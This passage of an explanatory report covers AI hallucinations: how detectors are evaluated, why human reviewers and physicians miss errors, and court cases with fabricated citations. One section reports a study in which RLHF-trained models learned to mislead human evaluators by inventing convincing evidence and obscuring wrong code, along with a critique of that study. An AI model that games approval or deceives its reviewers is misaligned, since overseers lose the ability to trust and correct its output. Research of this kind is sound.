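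A source check can also pass a false claim. The source may be wrong or out of date, or the model may treat a page that only mentions the subject as support for the claim. The check also misses omissions, as happens with summaries.

### Fourteen methods and three kinds of error

Most tests of detectors count all wrong answers together. Kim and colleagues separately tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on confabulations, semantic illusions and expressed uncertainty. To make sure the methods were used properly, they had the researchers who developed each method run the experiments.

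They thought this necessary partly because only 23% of the published papers they audited treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Another 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge to fix its errors, but most of those had never tested whether rewording the question was enough. Nineteen of the 24 authors surveyed thought it important to distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge that the model fails to use.

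Kim and colleagues sorted the errors with their rewording test, and the labels stabilized after about ten wordings. The labels were also fairly stable across decoding settings. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text under different settings only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

The table shows the average results for the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty. The invitation is the added instruction to write "I don't know" if uncertain.

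| Type of response | Share of wrong answers, no invitation | Missed, no invitation | Share of wrong answers, with invitation | Missed, with invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

Some confabulations remain after the invitation, and the model asserts these under every wording and instruction. The detectors missed half of them. The detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty, averaging 0.57, compared with 0.42 for each type of hallucination. Kim and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty, which a reader can already see, and are weakest on confident errors.

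The 50.4% figure applies to few answers. Out of 100 wrong answers, about 4 were confabulations of this stubborn kind, so the detectors missed about 2 of them. Of the same 100 answers, they missed about 23 semantic illusions. The 50.4% is also an average, and results varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

The high scores for expressed uncertainty may be less of a failure than they seem. The detectors saw only the original question, while the invitation was one of the extra conditions for sorting the errors. Most of the questions in the "expressed uncertainty" group moved there from the confabulation group because a single response to the invitation expressed doubt. The answer to the original question was probably still confident and false, and if so, the detector was right to flag it. The two groups together have a miss rate of about 34% without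 the invitation and 33% with it, as we would expect if Kim and colleagues had sorted the same answers in two ways.

Their comparison of signals is probably more useful for choosing a detector. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal activity detected confabulations best, and those that rely on doubt in its wording detected them worst. This fits the results for probes on invented names, though each group contained only a few methods and some methods belonged to more than one group. The uncertainty-based methods corrected only about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, and at most 4% of the confabulations.

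These results all come from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answering short factual questions without documents. Larger models hold more factual knowledge and may make a different mix of errors. The results also don't cover summaries, long answers or false reports of completed work.

### Why published scores can be too high

To score a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and counted answers that score below a threshold as hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues show that this method can be badly wrong.

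Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the reference answer is "Jane Austen". One model answers, "The novel was written by the English author Jane Austen in the early nineteenth century." Two of its fifteen words match the reference, so it scores about 0.24, below the usual threshold of 0.3, and counts as a hallucination. Another model answers "Jane Eyre". One of its two words matches, so it scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

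With these labels, a detector can score well by flagging long answers. Janiak and colleagues found that basic statistics about answer length often matched or beat more elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy. When they replaced ROUGE with GPT-4o mini as judge, some scores fell sharply. The largest drop was for perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, whose AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on Mistral 7B's answers to real Google queries. The abstract gives this drop as 45.9%, but that is a percentage of the lower score, and the drop is 31% of the original score.

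Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on the same Mistral answers, but its average score on Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed, so not every result was inflated. ROUGE probably distorts the scores most when a model answers in full sentences and the reference answers are only a few words long.

The test sets can also give away the labels. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models. A simple measure of text similarity, with no access to the models' internals, scored nearly perfectly on some widely used test sets, so the wording must have revealed which answers were labelled as hallucinations. When the researchers controlled for this, most of the established methods performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were two probes trained on labelled examples of the models' internal activity. The researchers designed one of these probes themselves,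 so an independent test would be valuable.

Theory suggests that labelled errors matter. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a detector that sees only correct examples faces a problem as hard as identifying an unknown language from samples of it, which is often impossible. The earlier training examples 4, 8, 16 and 32, for instance, fit both "powers of two" and "multiples of four". If a model then produces 12, the detector can't tell whether that is an error unless it has also seen 12 labelled as wrong. The paper also proves that labelled errors make reliable detection possible, but only after the detector has seen enough examples, and a real detector may have far too few.

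### False alarms when errors are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% flags 16 of the 20 wrong answers, but if its specificity is 90%, it also flags 98 of the 980 right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
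| Passed | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags (about 14%) are correct, so someone who checks them all will usually find nothing wrong. The detector is still useful, because checking 114 answers instead of 1,000 finds 16 of the 20 errors. But it misses the other 4, so about 0.5% of the answers that appear safe are wrong.

When the same detector checks a weaker model, a larger share of its flags are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, it would raise 240 flags and two thirds would be correct, though it would miss 40 errors. If a better model made only 5 errors, about 4% of the flags would be correct. As models improve, a detector therefore has to raise fewer false alarms to remain as useful. With 20 errors and the same sensitivity, half of the flags would be correct only if the specificity rose to about 98.4%.

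The figures in the example are close to those of real detectors. At the same rate of false alarms, the adapted probe caught 72% of the invented details in long factual answers. The source check caught 80.6% of the planted errors but had more false alarms. If 20 in every 1,000 details were wrong, it would flag about 171 of them, and only 16 of those would be actual errors.

Combining two detectors can reduce either the misses or the false alarms, but usually not both. Suppose two detectors have the sensitivity and specificity in the example and make independent mistakes. Accepting a flag from either detector would catch about 19 of the 20 errors but produce about 205 flags in total. Requiring both to flag an answer would reduce the total to about 23, more than half of them for real errors, but would miss about 7 errors.

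Real detectors are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Pawar and colleagues looked at hallucinations that semantic entropy missed because all the sampled answers meant the same thing, and tried to catch them with an uncertainty score based on token probabilities. Depending on the set of tasks, 21–56% of these hallucinations had a lower uncertainty score than the typical correct answer. A classifier that combined both kinds of signal was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons. It needed labelled hallucinations from the same kind of task, and Pawar and colleagues did not test it on tasks without such labels.

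## Why human reviewers miss errors

A detector can flag an answer, but a person still has to decide whether the answer is wrong and what to do about it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that studies of AI users often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which may not expose an error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

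A person can doubt an answer, try to check it and still rely on it. Suppose a tenant asks her landlord's chatbot how much notice she must give, and it answers "one month". She vaguely remembers two, so she looks for her lease but can't find it. Her letter has to go out today, so she writes "one month".

In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues summarise, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false information in a language model's responses while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. The people who relied too heavily on the model often copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information despite hesitating over it.

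Nearly every study in Blanchard and colleagues' review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. So when participants accept a wrong answer, researchers often can't tell whether the participants never doubted it or doubted it but failed to find the error. A warning might help someone who had no doubts, but someone who looked for the error and missed it needs a better way to check.

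### Judging an answer by how it reads

People often judge a speaker's competence by watching for hesitation, muddled reasoning or misused terms. These cues are of little use with a language model, because its answers can be fluent even when they are wrong.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge whether a language model's answer is right. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and rated how likely each was to be right. When the answers came with the models' ordinary explanations, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is random guessing. Confidence scores computed from the models' token probabilities, which the participants never saw, reached 0.75 to 0.78.

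The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

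Participants also overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. This is weaker evidence than the AUROC results, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of the set right, so anyone used to a chatbot's ordinary performance would have guessed too high. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers.

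### Training on human approval

If people approve answers that merely look right, training on their approval could produce more convincing errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small language models, one for questions about long stories and one for programming problems. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually relies on a reward model to predict people's approval. For the programs, Wen and colleagues used a simpler stand-in for approval, whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

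They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the models' output before and after this training. The reviewers had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output on the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong output accepted, before | Wrong output accepted, after |
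|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. After training, the story model wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

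In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the original study's training. The software cut each story to about a tenth of the average story length before passing it to the model, which left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model was given none of the story. A model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

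Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories, a newer language model and a chain of thought. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human part of the experiment or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

Wen and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes errors more persuasive, though Chandna and colleagues accept that it could. But the reviewers' judgements still show that people can become much worse at spotting errors when only the presentation changes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct output instead, the models misled reviewers far less often.

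### When checking costs as much as the work

The stories in that experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes 15 minutes, but the reviewers had only three minutes. They could look up a few passages but otherwise had to judge the argument by how it read.

Reviewers in ordinary work face a similar choice. If a report takes an hour to write and 50 minutes to check properly, a model that drafts it instantly saves only ten minutes. To save more, the reviewer has to leave something unchecked.

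Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, show how much the effort of checking varies between tasks. They asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge models' answers to questions of varying difficulty. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as hard. They rarely accepted them on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Someone who can't unscramble "ngiotuq" can still confirm "quoting" by crossing off the letters. But to check a claim about the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, a reviewer has to find the nearby cities and compare their populations, which is the same work as answering the question without a model.

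Zhou and colleagues compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The early models often gave nothing that counted as an answer. Later models, particularly those with post-training, gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. They were not much more likely to avoid the hardest questions than easier ones.

Some newer models, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 4 Carbon, don't follow this trend and often abstain instead of guessing. Zhou and colleagues excluded models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, so their study did not test whether people overlook those models' errors as often. More recent experiments with physicians are better evidence on this question.

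A reviewer without the relevant expertise may be unable to check an answer even with plenty of time. Steyvers and colleagues let participants give their own answers to the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Choosing a different answer didn't improve their accuracy, because they didn't know enough to find a better one.

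### Automation bias and rare errors

Experts who can check an answer may not do it. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept an automated system's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Aviation researchers described it long before chatbots existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They explained that people have limited attention and give less of it to a system they expect to be right.

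People also struggle to stay alert for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like hand for an occasional double step, and within half an hour they were missing more of them. In a 2005 visual search experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed a much larger share of targets when the targets were rare.

Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes. If one answer in five is wrong, a careful reviewer finds an error about every 25 minutes. If one in 200 is wrong, the reviewer finds one about every 17 hours. At that error rate, a reviewer who stops checking and accepts every answer will still be right 99.5% of the time, and may conclude that checking was unnecessary.

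A more accurate model can lead to less careful review. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's error rate falls from 20% to 0.5%, and that reviewers who used to catch 80% of the errors now catch 20%. The share of answers that are wrong and get past review falls tenfold, from 4% to 0.4%, even though the model's error rate fell fortyfold.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists' trust in AI. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

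| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column. The experiment also doesn't test whether radiologists stay alert when errors are rare, since 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

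### Physicians who received wrong advice

Researchers have since run randomised trials with chatbots. In *Trust or Verify?* (2025), 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned each physician either error-free recommendations or ones with deliberately planted, clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

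Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it evidently did not protect them fully. Physicians who never consulted ChatGPT could not be misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect. Like the mammogram experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of correct advice.

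Other experiments suggest that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell significantly below where it started when the AI was wrong. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

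A trial in lung pathology found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists lost accuracy after seeing an AI prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). But only 120 of the predictions were wrong, so there were few chances for pathologists to be misled. By the researchers' strict definition, adopting a wrong prediction caused harm in 12 observations, a tenth of those where the prediction was wrong. The total harm from automation bias therefore depends on both how often the system is wrong and how readily people follow it.

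### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

A general warning is the easiest remedy, but it has some of the weakest evidence behind it. It applies equally to every answer, so it gives readers no reason to check a particular one. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), some medical students saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the notice didn't change how readily the students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) made people trust AI less as a source of information, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them just as much.

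A more specific remedy is to highlight doubtful words. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested this on 400 people who answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated quantities from images. Other participants saw a permanent disclaimer, or advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each remedy reduced over-reliance on the model in at least some conditions, but none generally made people better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants even became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

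Steyvers and colleagues examined what happens when the wording of an explanation matches the model's confidence. From existing ratings, they selected the cases in which "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" happened to fit the model's computed confidence. In those cases, participants were better at judging whether the model's answers were correct, but this did not make their own answers more accurate.

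Physicians can make better use of a warning because they have knowledge to fall back on. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of them. The treatment group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark, as well as an accuracy rating and traffic light for each case. The researchers derived the rating from three language models of different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

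This is one of the more encouraging results, though the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors that models tend to share. If all three models accepted a false statement, the light would presumably be green, and physicians might trust the answer more than they would have without the light.

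Telling people where a system tends to fail also seems to help. When Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people descriptions of these failures for AI systems in three domains, they became better at detecting errors and deciding when to rely on the system. But somebody has to discover the pattern of failures first, and many errors don't follow a known pattern.

### Explanations and citations

An explanation could help a reviewer find a faulty step, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in a large preregistered experiment that explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

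The form of the explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms. The table shows how much more accurate radiologists with advice were than those working alone, and how often they followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis (or the first on its list) was wrong. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

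| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over working alone | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists did best when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, but they rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw hardly any explanation. Part of the gain may come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned this way. The gain remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three forms or wrong in all three. This restriction left out many of the cases where advice could make a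 difference.

The ranked list was the most misleading, perhaps because it looked as if GPT-4 had already weighed the alternatives. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Citations are easier to check than reasoning, but readers can misjudge them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer with sources from a system built on Llama 4 Scout. They judged whether each source supported the system's answer and could change their own answers. None of the system's errors were planted.

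Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician's final answer depended heavily on whether the sources seemed to support the system's answer. Physicians who saw no support kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported the system did so in only 8 of 23.

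The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random, so physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it. Still, these physicians looked at the evidence, so a lack of checking doesn't fully explain their mistakes. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, they attempted verification, but it failed to expose the error and may have strengthened their reliance on the answer.

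### Deciding before seeing the answer

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the model's can compare the two. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a measure that makes people think before they accept advice. In a study of decisions about nutrition, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI.

Chanda and colleagues' physicians all recorded their own answers first, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct ones when the system gave them a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar problem in pathology. Medical experts first estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then did so again with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one that matched the advice. In 29, they changed from wrong to right. The 560 assessments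 include cases where the advice was right or agreed with the expert, so experts must have reversed correct judgements at a higher rate when wrong advice contradicted them. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

Neither study included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither can show how many more errors people would have accepted without an answer of their own. Everett and colleagues (2026) compared both orders in a randomised trial. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but they were not reliably better than the AI alone.

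## Errors in legal, official and medical work

Most of the errors in those experiments could not hurt anyone, because the patients were invented or nobody acted on the answers. In real work, an error that gets past every reviewer harms someone. Lawsuits provide the most detailed record of such errors. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* points out that lawyers' errors are comparatively easy to track because court proceedings are public and lawyers face sanctions for false claims.

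### Mata v. Avianca

Mata v. Avianca was the first well-known case in which lawyers cited court decisions made up by AI. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, used ChatGPT to research a response. His firm filed it in March 2023, and it cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

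Judge Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, describes several points at which someone could have stopped the error:

- Schwartz looked up one of the decisions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and couldn't find it. He assumed that it was unpublished or hard to access, because he did not think ChatGPT could invent a case.
- His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, since Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cited cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.
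- Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases and told the court that they couldn't find most of them. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it.
- The court ran its own search, then ordered the firm to produce the decisions. The lawyers sent excerpts and continued to stand by them.

The excerpts looked like court decisions, but anyone who read "Varghese" closely would have had doubts. It begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. Its citation leads to a different case. "Varghese" also cites "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", which doesn't exist at the stated citation. The Supreme Court did decide a case with that name, so someone who searched by name alone would have found a real case about something else.

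Schwartz was right to run a search, and it correctly found nothing, but he gave more weight to ChatGPT's answer.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly. The fake opinions also caused harm that the penalty didn't cover. Avianca paid its lawyers to search for cases that didn't exist, the court lost time, and a client in Mata's position may lose the chance to make arguments based on real decisions.

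### A judge who relied on an invented case

Avianca's lawyers and the court both caught the fake cases. In the California appeal *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), the opposing lawyer also caught a fake case, but the trial judge relied on it anyway.

A mother asked for a protective order for her young son, saying that his father had hit him, which the father denied. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited "Enrique M. v. Angelina V." from 2005, a case that does not exist. The brief also misstated California's statute by treating fear of imminent serious injury as a requirement for an order. It is one of four kinds of abuse the statute lists, any one of which is enough.

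The mother's lawyer pointed out both errors in a brief. The judge then refused the order in a ruling that reproduced that part of the brief almost word for word, with "Mother" in place of the mother's first name. The ruling also repeated a missing space after a section sign.

The appeal court reversed the ruling in May 2026 and sent the case to a different judge. By then about 17 months had passed, and the family still had no decision based on real law. The appeal court said only that the judge could not refuse the order on these grounds, not that the boy should have received it.

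The opinion never mentions AI, so AI's role is inferred from the kind of error. Misreading the statute may have done more harm than citing the fake case, since it made abuse harder to prove. Software that only checks whether cases exist would not have found the misreading.

A judge's signature on an order may not mean that the cases it cites are real. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, a law firm's account of a San Diego dispute over a dog, says the court's order repeated fabricated citations even though the losing side's own lawyer had drafted it. Neither the parties nor the court checked the citations first. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* reports that the appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases and warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders.

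When the other side said that one of the cases didn't exist, a brief's author, like Schwartz, had an explanation for why nobody could find it. The author blamed "inadequate database searches or unfamiliarity with standard legal reporters", in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

### Real cases that do not support the claim

The barrister Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, gives the rule for legal citations: "the authority must exist and it must say what you claim it says." Anyone with access to a legal database can check that a decision exists in about a minute, but checking what it says means reading and understanding it, which may take an hour.

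In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026), the chief judge of a US federal appeals court, writes that AI errors in legal briefs now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. She considers entirely fake cases easier to recognise. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in one brief. For example, the brief said that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when it had upheld the penalty. A reader who looked up the citation would have found a real case on the right subject.

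The lawyer said she had taken the wording from summaries in public databases. The judges had to do the checking she hadn't done, and they did not find the quotations in those summaries. They fined her $2,500. Her side had already won the appeal, so the errors apparently didn't change the result.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well software can find each type of error. They built a set of 1,300 excerpts, most from federal appeal briefs filed before lawyers widely used AI, and planted errors in them. The table shows the share of errors that GPT-5 found when it could search legal databases and the web.

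| Planted error | Share found |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a case with a different name | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation does not match the opinion | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The result for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official page numbering. The other results confirm that invented cases are the easiest errors to catch. The checker missed about one misrepresentation in six, and real ones may be subtler than those researchers plant.

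These figures also don't cover false alarms, which matter a great deal if most citations are sound. But the checker found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. In one, the lawyer had typed volume 216 instead of 276.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misrepresented cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The analysis could count only errors that someone had noticed, and misrepresentations are harder to notice, so their true share is probably larger.

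Removing a fake case doesn't necessarily correct the error. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data for AI systems, describes an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted the fake citations from a filing but left in the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup. The amount imposed in the case, $110,204.38, is the largest on record against a US lawyer for such errors, though such amounts can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

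### Legal research tools that search real cases

Legal database companies now offer AI tools that search for relevant decisions and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), should make invented cases much less common. But the answer can still misdescribe a real case, and the search may return one that is irrelevant or has been overruled.

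Magesh and colleagues (*Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026) tested three AI legal research tools and found that each gave false or misleading information in 17% to 33% of cases. According to passages quoted by LLRX, the rate was over one in six for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and about one in three for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. All three did better than GPT-4, a general chatbot model.

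GPT-4 is several generations old, and the companies have had time to improve their tools, so these rates may not describe what lawyers use today. But Vaquill reports that a lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

A brand name can also lead a lawyer to check less. If a tool searches only real decisions, the lawyer may assume that its answers are sound and confirm that a cited case exists without reading it.

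In a newer study, Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o versions did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement didn't last. GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 6.57%, a statistically significant worsening.

This rate is lower than the ones for legal research tools, but it counts citations, whereas Magesh and colleagues counted responses. The drafts contained about ten citations each on average. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a draft of ten citations would be

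$$1 - (1 - 0.0657)^{10} \approx 0.49$$

So about half of such drafts would contain a bad citation, or fewer if the errors cluster in the same drafts. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so the test doesn't cover the newest free models. Liu and colleagues add that newer versions cite more cases per document, including less familiar ones, so a draft takes longer to check even if the error rate stays the same.

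### Counting the cases

The most widely used count of court decisions involving AI hallucinations is Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database had 712 entries at the end of December 2025. Charlotin's copy of 30 May 2026 had 1,522, and Vaquill reported 2,184 by 10 October. Vaquill also analysed the 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months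 or so of 2026.

The total is still growing, but recent reports suggest that new cases are no longer arriving faster. In spring 2026 Charlotin told Scientific American that the flow had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of the year.

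The count alone doesn't show what caused the change. Lawyers may have become more careful, or chatbots may invent fewer cases. Judges may also have stopped remarking on an error they now see all the time, or fake cases may have given way to misrepresentations that nobody notices.

Canada has no such decline. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) cites figures from Courtready's separate database of Canadian decisions, which recorded 8 in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 between January and late September 2026.

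These figures are not error rates, because they leave out every error that no one noticed, and nobody knows how many court documents people have written with AI. The 2,184 cases would be about 2% of 100,000 such documents, but about 0.02% of 10 million. The database shows that the problem is widespread and that the same checks keep failing, but a lawyer can't use it to work out how risky a particular tool is.

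Not all the entries record a punishment. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000. Most entries don't name the AI tool used. Of the 117 that do, ChatGPT is the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers.

### Who pays for a false citation

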